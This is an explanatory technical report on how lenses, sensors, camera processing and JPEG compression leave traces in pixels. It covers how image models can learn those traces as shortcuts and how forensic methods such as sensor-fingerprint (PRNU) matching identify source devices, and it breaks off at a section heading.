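# How image models exploit traces of cameras and processing, and how forensic methods can detect it

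## How images carry traces of their origin and how a trace becomes a shortcut

Digital images carry patterns left by the equipment and software that produced them. The lens, the sensor, the camera's internal processing, file compression and any later resizing each alter the pixel values in a regular way, usually too slightly for the eye to notice. Image forensics, the field that establishes where pictures come from and whether anyone has altered them, has worked with such patterns for about two decades. Models trained to recognise the content of images also receive these patterns. When a pattern tends to occur with the correct answer in the training examples, a model can use the pattern to reach that answer and learn little about the content.

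Acquisition traces come from the device or its settings at capture, while processing traces come from later steps such as compression, sharpening or resizing. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) classifies camera make and model, exposure, aperture, focal length and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting) as acquisition properties, and JPEG compression, sharpening, and the amount and method of resizing as processing properties. Some processing happens inside the camera, since most cameras sharpen and compress images before saving them, and a photo editor can do both again later.

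### From light to file

Light first passes through the lens. Glass bends different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, so the red, green and blue versions of an edge do not quite line up, which is called lateral chromatic aberration. Lenses also make straight lines look curved and darken the corners of the frame. Cameras correct the darkening with a mask that the manufacturer calibrates in the factory. *Beyond PRNU* (2021), a paper on identifying source cameras, explains that lens distortion indicates the camera model because different models have different lens systems.

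The sensor behind the lens is a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge. A photodiode measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, most often in the arrangement that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how phone cameras process pictures, reports that how much of each wavelength the filters pass depends on the sensor's make and model. Each photodiode also responds to the same light slightly more or less strongly than its neighbours. This creates a fixed pattern in every picture the sensor takes, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU) or the sensor fingerprint. *Combining PRNU and noiseprint for robust and efficient device source identification* (2020) describes the pattern as unique to each device and stable in time, so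 it can distinguish one phone from thousands of the same model. Sensor noise also has a random part, which grows when the camera raises its gain in dim light and therefore carries information about the gain setting.

At this point each pixel holds only one of its three colour values. The camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are interpolated. Because the filter mosaic repeats, the interpolation repeats too, which leaves a periodic correlation between neighbouring pixels. Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, notes that this periodicity produces strong peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. Demosaicing algorithms are mostly proprietary and typically differ between camera models, so this correlation is also a trace of the camera model.

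A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, then balances the colours, adjusts the tones, removes noise and sharpens. Two manufacturers may buy the same chip and tune it differently. Some also tune the same camera differently for different markets. Delbracio and colleagues mention that buyers in Asia and South America often get somewhat stronger colours than buyers in Europe and North America. On phones, Google's HDR+ also merges two to eight frames, tile by tile, and the remaining noise can be stronger in some parts of the picture than in others. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes how neural networks are taking over some of these steps on smartphones. The traces left by this stage can be specific to a camera model, a shooting mode or a sales region.

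Finally, the camera compresses the picture, typically as a JPEG. JPEG compression divides the picture into small square blocks and rounds off detail within each, which leaves a faint grid along the block boundaries. Sets of numbers called quantisation tables determine how coarse the rounding is, and many camera makers write their own. An analyst can therefore use the grid and the rounding to tell that a picture was compressed, how strongly, and sometimes by which camera model or program.

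A website may later compress the file again, and whoever assembles a training set usually resizes every picture to a common size, computing each new pixel from several old ones. Resizing blurs away some of the earlier traces and adds a regular pattern of its own. Pictures that one team downloaded from one site and shrank with one program share this pattern, whatever cameras took them, so it identifies the pipeline they went through.

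"Source" can thus mean a device, a model, a group of settings or a pipeline, and a single photograph has all of them at once. A tool built for one level treats traces of the others as noise. Methods that extract the PRNU, for example, remove most of the model-specific traces, although those traces help to tell camera models apart. Traces from different levels can also be confused. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) warns that recent phones process their pictures so heavily that many devices may leave the same pattern, which can be mistaken for the fingerprint of a single phone.

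Cameras also save metadata next to the pixels, in text fields called Exif tags that record the capture time, GPS position and exposure settings. Image models normally receive only the pixels, so the tags cannot influence them. Social networks routinely strip the tags on upload, but this does not remove the traces in the pixels. Researchers use the tags as ground truth. Ramos and colleagues, for example, collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their Exif data to test what vision models retain about the camera.

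### What training rewards

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a score for each of several categories, such as "sick" and "healthy". A vision encoder stops before the scoring step and returns a list of numbers, called the representation, which other programs can use to classify, search or compare images. Ideally, images with similar content have similar representations. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network for chest X-rays that contains both parts. Successive layers transform the pixels into a representation of 1,024 numbers, and a last layer, the prediction layer, weights and combines those numbers into a probability of disease. Researchers often evaluate such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the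 chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f of the image x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive. Training draws on any useful feature the network can compute, because the error it minimises does not depend on whether a person could see that feature.

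Their experiment supports this. They altered each training picture almost imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as something else, relabelled the picture as that class, and trained a new network on the results. The new labels looked wrong to humans, yet the new network classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. Features that people can't see can evidently be very useful for prediction, but these were whatever features the first network had learned, and the experiment doesn't link them to cameras.

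A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in data where the two are unrelated. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on ordinary benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Benchmarks don't reveal the problem because developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so an accidental regularity in the collection predicts the label in both.

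Some shortcuts rely on features that anyone can see. One network recognises cows on grass but fails to recognise them on a beach. Another, trained to detect pneumonia, learned to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Someone looking through the images may notice the grass or the token, and can crop it out.

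Lens and compression traces give no such warning. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found one unexpectedly. They cut pairs of neighbouring patches from photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch held relative to the first, expecting that this would require recognising objects. They left a gap between the patches and shifted them at random so that the network could not rely on lines continuing from one patch to the next. For some images, the network still solved the task by detecting chromatic aberration. It used the separation between green and magenta to locate each patch relative to the lens, and so could work out the patches' relative position. To confirm this, they trained a network to predict the absolute position of a patch. Its overall accuracy was not very high, but on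 the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

### When a trace becomes a shortcut

Many traces are harmless. A trace becomes a shortcut only if it remains in the model's input, correlates with the label, and is easier to learn than the content.

Whether a trace survives depends on how the developers prepare the images. Shrinking, blurring and recompression weaken fine patterns but rarely erase them. When Doersch and colleagues removed the green–magenta differences from their patches, the error on the best tenth of images rose from 0.255 to 0.321, so the network lost a little over half of its advantage over guessing.

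*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes world-induced from sampling-induced correlations with the label, and camera traces can have either kind. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million captioned web images that still had their Exif tags. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and kitchens. The football correlation is world-induced, since photographers stand far from the match and even a fair sample would probably contain it. A link between a scanner and a disease is more often sampling-induced, meaning that it comes from how someone assembled the dataset.

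The clearest evidence on ease of learning comes from artificial data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They gave small networks a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a second feature that did so only 85% of the time but was 64 times stronger in the input. The networks relied on the second feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and further layers increased it.

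In a version with pictures, a standard image network favoured whichever feature covered more pixels, even when that feature was less reliable. Compression and sensor traces cover the whole frame, which should make a network more likely to use them, but they are also very faint, and the experiment does not show which property matters more. Stojnić and colleagues provide more direct evidence, as they could already read processing traces well from the output of the second of the five blocks of layers in their networks. The conditions also interact. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label rose.

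Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, imagines two sites, one with only Siemens scanners and the other with only Philips scanners. More people smoke near the Siemens site, so nodules associated with smoking are more common there. The site is a confounder because it influences both the scanner and the disease.

In a simpler example, two clinics use different scanners and contribute 1,000 patients each; 800 are sick at the first and 200 at the second. A model that recognises only the scanner, and labels everyone from the first clinic sick and everyone from the second healthy, is right for 1,600 of the 2,000 patients. Its accuracy is 80% and its AUC is 0.80, and a random test split of the same data would give about the same figures. Within either clinic, its AUC is 0.5. At a third hospital that uses the same type of scanner as the first clinic,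 and where 10% of patients are sick, the model would label everyone sick and be right for only 10% of them. Kooi describes the extreme case, in which manufacturer and disease coincide completely in the training data. A model can then score perfectly in training and fall to 50% on a test set where each manufacturer supplies half of the images in each class.

### Present, encoded, relied on

It is easy to confuse whether a trace is present, whether a model encodes it, and whether the model relies on it. A trace is present if a forensic method can find it in the pixels. A model encodes the trace if someone can predict it from the model's representation. A model relies on the trace if changing it while keeping the content the same changes the output. In the example of the two clinics, the scanner's trace could be present in every image and encoded by the network even if the network based its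 diagnosis only on the patient's lungs.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a model encodes a property, such as which scanner produced an image. They freeze the model and train a simple linear classifier to predict the property from the model's representations. A successful probe does not show that the model relies on that information, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output layer multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0. Probes recover i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, but neither unit affects the output.

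Glocker and colleagues demonstrated the same gap in full-sized networks, using patients' self-reported race in place of a camera trace. An earlier study had found that a probe could predict race from the representations of a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, and had concluded that such networks were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues repeated the probe on several networks. Its AUC for White, Asian and Black patients was 0.78, 0.80 and 0.78 with the disease detector; 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78 with a network trained only on everyday photographs; and 0.70, 0.75 and 0.67 with a network that had random weights. The last two networks had never been trained on medical images, so the probe's results on them could not have come from the networks learning to use race in diagnosis.

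A failed probe is weak evidence too, since a linear classifier can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting models, lists concluding "not encoded" from low probe accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing. It also says that heat maps showing which parts of an input mattered, a popular alternative, are not sufficient evidence of what a model uses.

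Stojnić and colleagues therefore measure both how well a probe identifies a trace and how much the trace interferes with recognising the content. They trained networks on three sets of web images, one with the natural link between camera settings and topic, one with a stronger link, and one with a weaker link. Training on the set with the stronger link consistently produced more interference, but the probe results were inconclusive.

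## Identifying a single device from its sensor noise

Testing whether a model uses a trace requires first finding that trace in the pixels. The most demanding case is linking a picture to one particular camera, which forensic analysts do with the sensor fingerprint (PRNU). Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan introduced the method in 2005. Law enforcement agencies now use it worldwide, often in investigations of child abuse images, and prosecutors have presented its results in court. It can also show which pictures in a dataset came from the same device when the metadata is gone. Its failures on recent phones have exposed strong patterns that whole ranges of devices share, and a model could learn those patterns as well.

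### Estimating the fingerprint

The method assumes that a sensor records a scene as follows, in the form that Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, give:

I = I₀ + K·I₀ + Θ

Here I is the recorded picture, I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is the fingerprint, and Θ is all other noise. Each symbol is a grid with one number per pixel, and the grids are multiplied pixel by pixel. K is slightly positive where a pixel responds too strongly and negative where it responds too weakly. A pixel with a gain error of 1% has K = 0.01, so it records a true brightness of 100 as 101 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At a brightness of 10, the error is only a tenth of a grey level, so dark areas carry almost no fingerprint.

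This multiplicative model is an approximation. Fernández-Menduiña, Pérez-González and Masciopinto (2022), in *PRNU Emphasis*, proved that it holds only if the camera converts light to pixel values by a power law (a gamma curve), and real cameras deviate from one. They replaced the factor I₀ with a function g(I₀), estimated for each camera. A simple substitute, g(x) = 255x − x², also worked well. It peaks at mid-grey and falls to zero at black and white. The zero at white makes sense because an overexposed pixel reads 255 whatever its gain. On 15 cameras, the estimated function raised the rate of correct matches by 4.93% on average, at a false positive rate of 1%. Most work still uses the standard model despite its lower accuracy.

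A one-level error is invisible in a single picture if random noise typically shifts each pixel by 5 levels. The analyst therefore collects several reference pictures from the camera, denoises each one, and subtracts the result from the original:

Wᵢ = Iᵢ − F(Iᵢ)

F is the denoising filter and Wᵢ is the noise residual of picture i. The subtraction removes most of the scene, but some edges and textures remain. Evenly lit pictures, such as photographs of a bright blue sky, give the cleanest residuals.

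The next step combines the residuals into an estimate of the fingerprint, written K̂:

K̂ = Σ Wᵢ·Iᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

Both sums run over the reference pictures, separately for each pixel. Dividing one residual by the brightness, Wᵢ/Iᵢ, gives a rough estimate of K that is poor where the picture is dark. The formula averages these estimates, weighting each by the squared brightness, Iᵢ². If the remaining noise follows a bell curve of constant width, this average is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of K that makes the observed residuals most probable.

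Averaging pictures divides their random noise by the square root of the number of pictures. With 50 pictures of brightness 100, the noise falls from 5 levels to 5/√50, or about 0.7, while the gain error stays at one level because it is the same in every picture. With ten pictures, the noise is still about 1.6 levels.

Finally, the analyst subtracts the mean of each column of K̂ from that column, then does the same for each row. This removes regular patterns that colour interpolation and the sensor's row and column circuits leave. These patterns can be the same in many cameras.

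### Comparing a picture with the fingerprint

To test whether a camera took a given picture, the analyst computes that picture's residual R and correlates it with I·K̂, the pattern the camera would have left in this particular scene. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, write the correlation as:

C(x, y) = (1/MN) Σ R(m, n) · (I·K̂)(m + x, n + y)

M and N are the height and width of the picture, the sum runs over all pixels (m, n), and (x, y) is a shift of one pattern against the other, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. At zero shift, the two patterns line up if they came from the same sensor. At any other shift, they should agree only by chance. The signed peak-to-correlation energy (sPCE) compares the two cases:

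sPCE = sign(C(0, 0)) · C(0, 0)² / E

E is the average of C(x, y)² over all shifts outside a 5 × 5 square around zero. The sign keeps a strong negative correlation from counting as a match. If the score exceeds a threshold, usually 60, the analyst concludes that the camera took the picture. At a score of 60, the correlation at zero shift is √60, or about 7.7, times its typical size elsewhere.

The threshold of 60 comes from *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which used over a million Flickr photographs from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At that threshold, the test found 97.62% of true matches and produced about one false match in 100,000 comparisons, according to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025).

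They also use a simpler score that is generally close to this one, the number of pixels times the squared correlation coefficient. Because this score grows with the number of pixels, even such a faint signal can be detectable. In the worked example, if gain errors of 1% are typical, the correlation coefficient between one residual and the fingerprint is only about 0.16, but over a million pixels the score is about 26,000. Real scores are often far lower, since scene detail leaks into the residuals and many sensors have weaker fingerprints.

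### What weakens a match

Because the score grows with the number of pixels, cropping lowers it. Cutting a 12-megapixel picture down to 512 × 512 pixels leaves one forty-seventh of its area, so a score of 2,000 would drop to about 43, below the threshold. The analyst must also locate the crop in the original frame by trying every possible shift and taking the highest correlation, which makes a high value more likely to occur by chance. Moderate crops do less harm. Baar, van Houten and Geradts (2012), in *Camera identification by grouping images from database, based on shared noise patterns*, still found a clear distinction between matching and mismatching cameras using only the central 1024 × 1024 pixels of pictures of about 8 megapixels.

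Downsampling does more damage, because it averages out the gain errors of neighbouring pixels. In *PRNU-Bench*, Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025) photographed an office with 126 camera sensors. They took the reference pictures from one side of the room and the test pictures from the other, so that similar content could not produce a match. For 76 of the sensors, they estimated each fingerprint from five pictures, then matched test pictures to the closest fingerprint. With a neural denoiser and ordinary correlation, the match was correct for 59% of pictures resized to 1400 × 1400 pixels, 41% at 1024 × 1024, and 13% at 768 × 768. Guessing would be right about 1.3% of the time. Many image models take even smaller inputs, so an individual sensor's fingerprint is probably very weak by the time it reaches them.

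Using only five reference pictures makes the test deliberately hard. Croitoru and colleagues note that ordinary correlation typically needs more than 50 for the best accuracy. They reduced the need for references by training a network on the pixel-by-pixel product of fingerprint and residual. Combining this network with correlation at two resolutions raised accuracy to 74% on cameras it had not been trained on. Because the network's input is a product of two noise patterns, it contains less information about the scene than the pictures themselves do. A network trained to identify cameras directly from pictures may use something other than PRNU.

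The pixels must also line up. A rotated picture is easy to handle, since the analyst can try all four orientations. Digital zoom, video stabilisation and lens correction are harder, because they move pixels by amounts that can vary across the frame. Montibeller and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploiting PRNU and Linear Patterns in Forensic Camera Attribution*, write that increasingly complex lens distortion correction is "seriously hampering" camera attribution. HDR modes, which merge several exposures to capture both bright and dark areas, can shift parts of the picture in different directions.

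JPEG compression also removes part of the fingerprint, so stronger compression weakens the match. The million images in the 2009 test were JPEGs, so matching still works at the compression quality cameras normally use.

### Grouping pictures without a camera

The same comparison works between two pictures when no camera is available. A single residual is a very noisy fingerprint, so the usual approach is to build up groups of pictures and average the residuals in each group, which gives a cleaner fingerprint as the group grows.

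Baar and colleagues, at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, split a collection into blocks of 50 pictures and extract a residual from each picture. They pick one picture at random to start a group, add every picture whose residual correlates with it above a threshold, and replace the group's pattern with the average of its members' residuals. They repeat this until no more pictures join, then start a new group from the remaining pictures. Once every block is sorted, they compare the groups' patterns across blocks and merge those that match. Collections of up to 500 pictures took about 30 minutes. Each group contained pictures from only one camera, but there were often about 1.5 times as many groups as cameras, because the method split some cameras' pictures between groups.

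The threshold had to rise as the groups grew to keep false matches at 1%. If the patterns of different cameras were entirely independent, averaging would not make them correlate more, so the rise suggests that the cameras had something in common, which became more visible once averaging had removed the random noise.

*Large-scale image clustering based on camera fingerprints* (2017) describes grouping images by camera in large collections as especially difficult when there are many more cameras than pictures per camera, since few groups then grow large enough to give a clean pattern. Web-scraped training sets usually fit this description. Grouping would be more likely to work on a medical dataset with thousands of images from a handful of devices, if the original files still exist at full resolution and the devices leave a comparable fingerprint.

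### Patterns that many cameras share

All of this depends on each sensor having its own fingerprint and on the software adding nothing similar. Forensic researchers call a pattern that breaks the second condition a non-unique artefact. Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022), in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, represent it by adding one term, ε, to the sensor model:

I = I₀ + K·I₀ + Θ + ε

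If two phones add the same ε, their pictures correlate even though their sensors differ. Averaging reference pictures doesn't remove this correlation, because it preserves ε as well as K.

The first broad evidence of the problem came in 2020 from *A leak in PRNU based source identification*, by Massimo Iuliani, Marco Fontani and Alessandro Piva. They collected about 33,000 Flickr pictures from 372 phones and 114 cameras, and compared each picture with fingerprints from other devices of the same model. At a threshold of 60, which should have produced almost no matches, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in at least one resolution for 9 of the 45 phone models and 7 of the 25 camera models. It was 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 at 12 megapixels, 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro, and 99.2% for the Fujifilm X-T30. Serial numbers in the Fujifilm pictures' metadata confirmed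 that those pictures came from different cameras.

A higher threshold would not have solved this, because false matches often scored above the median true match. But every other iPhone model in the test had a false-match rate below 1%, and the Huawei Mate 20 Pro's rate was 27.4% at 20 megapixels and zero at 40. The study could not trace the false matches to a single cause, and later work has found several causes.

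Butora and Bas examined the Leica Q2, which had a false positive rate of 38%. Five of the seven sources of Leica pictures produced false matches, and the metadata of all five mentioned Adobe Lightroom or Photoshop. The 2020 study had tried to exclude edited pictures by checking one metadata tag, but it evidently missed these. The residuals of these pictures contained a pattern that repeated every 128 pixels in both directions. When Butora and Bas gave the software a uniform image, the same pattern appeared in the output. Adobe staff explained that the software adds the pattern when converting 16-bit colour values to 8 bits, to prevent visible bands in smooth areas such as skies. It has done so since at least 2014.

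Subtracting one fixed copy of the pattern fails, because rounding, JPEG settings and even the computer's processor change its exact form. Butora and Bas instead estimate the pattern by averaging all the 128 × 128 tiles of a residual, then subtract from each tile as much of the pattern as it contains. This removed all the false matches for the Leica. They only had to clean the reference pictures, because a pattern present on only one side of the comparison acts as ordinary noise. A repeating pattern does not explain the high false positive rates of the Nikon D780 and Z50, which showed no such pattern.

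**Apple's portrait mode.** This mode blurs the background to imitate a large lens. Blurring also removes the natural noise, so the phone adds artificial noise to make the background look realistic. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues model a blurred area as:

Z = Y′ + γ·G(Y′)·P + Φ

Z is the final picture, Y′ the blurred one and Φ the remaining noise. P is a noise pattern that is fixed for a given iPhone model and iOS version, γ depends on the ISO setting, and G depends on local brightness. The standard model describes a sensor fingerprint in nearly the same way, as a fixed pattern that scales with brightness, so it is unsurprising that the test fails to distinguish them. The iPhone 11 Pro collisions in the 2020 study involved three users, one of whom had uploaded only portrait-mode pictures. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues excluded the small blocks where they found the artificial noise from the comparison,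 and a threshold of 160 then left only one missed match.

They also searched for Apple's pattern in FFHQ, a collection of Flickr face photographs that researchers use to train image generators, and found it in about 18% of the 12-megapixel images. People use portrait mode mainly for people and pets, so in a general collection the pattern would probably correlate with a picture's subject, which is one of the conditions for a shortcut.

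*Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, October 2025) reported that the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ leave the same diagonal pattern in ordinary photographs. The pattern is so strong that the standard test could not distinguish individual phones, or even models. The cheaper A54, A55 and A56 share another pattern, and most comparisons within this series scored above 10,000, whether or not the photograph came from the phone it was compared with. The cause remains unclear.

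American versions of the S phones use different chips and lack the international pattern. The 2020 study tested only American versions, so that pattern cannot explain its Samsung collisions. Nisar Bhat and Bianchi had examined those same phones and found that the problem was concentrated in a subset of pictures. Among the Galaxy S10e pictures they labelled as affected, 99.8% of comparisons between different phones gave a false match. The figure was only about 10% for the Huawei Mate 20 Pro, so a single shared pattern is too simple an explanation for that phone. They also trained a classifier that correctly flagged 98.8% of affected test pictures. They appear to have trained and tested it on different pictures from the same phones, so its accuracy on new phones may be lower.

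An analyst can avoid the artefact on the international S10 by using the phone's professional mode, which can save raw sensor data without the processing that adds the diagonals. A fingerprint made from raw pictures matched 94% of the phone's ordinary photographs with no false matches, and most of the misses were HDR pictures. The analyst needs the phone itself, and the A-series phones do not save raw files.

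Even images that no camera took can match a camera's fingerprint. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared 150 AI-generated images with the fingerprints of 22 phones. At the threshold of 60, all the comparisons with ChatGPT 5 images gave a false match, as did 61% of those with Adobe's Firefly Image 4. They traced this to an anomaly in the corner pixel of the generated images, and the false matches disappeared when they kept only the central 512 × 512 pixels. But cropping also discards most of the image, which lowers every score, so this result does not prove that the corner was the only cause. Cropping might also remove many of a phone's true matches.

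### Do modern phones still have a usable fingerprint?

These findings could mean either that heavy processing destroyed the sensor's own pattern or that the pattern is still there beneath a stronger one that many phones share. In October 2026, Loison and colleagues presented evidence for the second explanation.

They gathered pictures from 30 recent phones: ten Google Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL, ten Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, and ten iPhone 17 Pro Max. To keep the processing constant, they used only pictures without digital zoom whose metadata matched the most common profile for that model and software version. They used 20 pictures from each phone to make its fingerprint and another 20 for testing. They compared test pictures only with phones of the same model and software version, where a shared pattern does the most harm.

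With the ordinary sPCE, the scores of right and wrong phones overlapped in every group. Limiting false matches to 5% took thresholds between 213 and 2,652, far above the usual 60, and most true matches then failed. Loison and colleagues therefore changed the score. They subtract the average score that the same picture gets with the other phones in the group:

ΔsPCE = sPCE(candidate) − average sPCE(other phones of the same model and software)

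Suppose a picture scores 900 with the phone that took it and 830, 850 and 870 with three others (these numbers are invented). All four scores are far above the usual test's threshold of 60, so that test would match the picture to every phone. The new score subtracts the average of the other three phones' scores, which gives 900 − 850 = 50 for the right phone. The phone that scored 870 gets 870 − 860 = 10, and the remaining two get negative scores. The shared pattern raises all the original scores by a similar amount, and the subtraction removes most of that increase.

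The table gives the percentage of true matches that each score found when the threshold allowed 5% false matches.

| Model and software | Phones | sPCE | ΔsPCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 52.5 | 77.5 |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 50.8 | 60.0 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending BYLR | 5 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending CZF5 | 3 | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending BZBB | 2 | 47.5 | 70.0 |
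| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 13.8 | 90.0 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 11.2 | 93.8 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

Across all groups, the ordinary score correctly matched 216 of 600 test pictures, and the new score matched 422. Results improved most for the iPhones, which suggests that their shared pattern was hiding a fairly clear individual one. The new score still missed almost half of the true matches for the Samsung phones.

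Subtracting a shared component could not have produced gains of this size if processing had erased everything specific to the device. The device-specific signal that remains most likely comes from the sensor fingerprint. Unlike PRNU-Bench, the study did not require reference and test pictures to show different scenes, so similar content in one user's pictures may have contributed a little.

The result is much weaker as a basis for forensic practice. A false positive rate of 5% would implicate about 50 innocent phones in a search through 1,000, compared with one false match in 100,000 for the 2009 benchmark. The sample is too small to measure lower rates, since the groups with two phones had only 40 comparisons with the wrong phone, and 5% of those is two. Loison and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same scores they evaluated, and they recommend calibrating on separate phones in future.

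The new score is also limited because it depends on which phones are in the comparison. Whenever the experiment tested a wrong phone, the right one was among the others, which raised their average and lowered the wrong phone's score. In an investigation, the phone that took the picture may not be among the candidates. Wrong phones would then score around zero instead of mostly below it, and more of them would pass the threshold. For this reason, Loison and colleagues say the score is not yet suitable for operational use, and they suggest testing a fixed reference set of phones known not to be the suspect's.

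Such a set would have to match the model and software version of the phone that took the picture. Metadata may supply both, but if someone has removed it, the analyst has to infer them from the traces that the phone model and its software leave in the pixels.

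## Identifying camera models and processing steps

Traces shared by all devices of one model or all files from one pipeline probably matter more in training sets than traces of single devices. A set may contain only a few pictures from any one phone but many thousands from one scanner model or script, so a network has far more examples for linking the shared trace to a label.

### Demosaicing

Half of the pixels in a Bayer mosaic measure green, arranged like the dark squares of a chessboard. The simplest demosaicing method fills in the green value of each other pixel with the average of its four green neighbours. If these are 100, 104, 98 and 102, the camera fills in 101. An analyst can look for this pattern by predicting every green value in the finished picture as the average of its four neighbours. The prediction is almost exact at the filled-in pixels, but at the measured pixels the error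 depends on the scene and the noise. Small and large errors therefore alternate across the picture, producing a sharp peak in the frequency spectrum of the errors.

Real cameras use more elaborate weights, and many change them near edges. An analyst can estimate which weights best predict a picture's pixels and compare them with those of known cameras. Bayram, Sencar and Memon characterised interpolation algorithms using measures of periodic correlation that other researchers had developed to detect tampering. Two camera models that use the same interpolation algorithm would be hard to tell apart.

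JPEG compression damages this trace because it rounds off the finest detail first. *Noiseprint* (Cozzolino and Verdoliva, 2018) provides indirect evidence by comparing 15 methods for locating forged regions in pictures, using a score where 0 means no agreement with the truth and 1 means a perfect map. A method based on detecting disturbed demosaicing patterns scored 0.453 on uncompressed pictures, the best of the 15, but only 0.072 on JPEGs of quality 95. Compression may not explain the whole difference, because the two collections contained different forgeries and two of the four cameras behind the uncompressed pictures suited the method unusually well.

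### JPEG compression

A JPEG encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It usually stores the colour channels at a lower resolution, a step called chroma subsampling, because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour. Verdoliva notes that the rounding in this step leaves its own clues.

The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block b:

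C(u, v) = α(u)·α(v) · Σ b(x, y) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

The sum runs over the 64 pixels of the block, with x and y from 0 to 7. The factor α is 1/√8 when its argument is zero and 1/2 otherwise. Each of the 64 coefficients C(u, v) measures how strongly one wave pattern is present in the block. Higher values of u and v correspond to finer waves, and C(0, 0) is proportional to the block's average brightness.

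Finally, the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from the quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 43 becomes 4, and a program that opens the file turns this back into 40. Many programs scale one standard table according to a quality factor between 1 and 100, but camera makers and Adobe Photoshop use their own tables.

A JPEG file has to include its quantization table, so an analyst can read it directly. *Digital Image Ballistics from JPEG Quantization* (Farid, 2008) analysed the tables of one million Flickr pictures and described how comparing a picture's table with those of known cameras can confirm or rule out a source. For an unedited file, a mismatch is more informative than a match, because several cameras can share a table. *Digital Image Authentication from JPEG Headers* (Kee, Johnson and Farid) narrowed the possible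 sources by combining the table with other details of the file into a signature. These details included the codes that store the numbers compactly, the thumbnail and the format of the Exif data. The study collected signatures from 1.3 million pictures by 773 cameras and phones. For 62% of the pictures, the signature belonged to a single camera, and for 80%, to three or fewer.

Such a database quickly goes out of date. *Towards Open-Set Forensic Source Grouping on JPEG Header Information* describes keeping one current as close to impossible with reasonable resources, and proposes assigning unknown models to a manufacturer instead.

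Image models do not receive the file header, and saving a picture again replaces it. But quantisation also leaves a trace in the pixels. If an analyst applies the cosine transform to a decompressed picture, the coefficients cluster at multiples of the original step sizes, so the analyst can work out the quantisation table from their spacing. This works only while the original grid of 8 × 8 blocks is intact.

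The way an encoder rounds can also leave a trace. Some encoders always round down, which makes the coefficients slightly too low. All 64 wave patterns are positive in the top-left corner of the block, so the errors add up there and darken that pixel slightly. Verdoliva lists these "JPEG dimples" among the features specific to camera models.

### Compressing a picture twice

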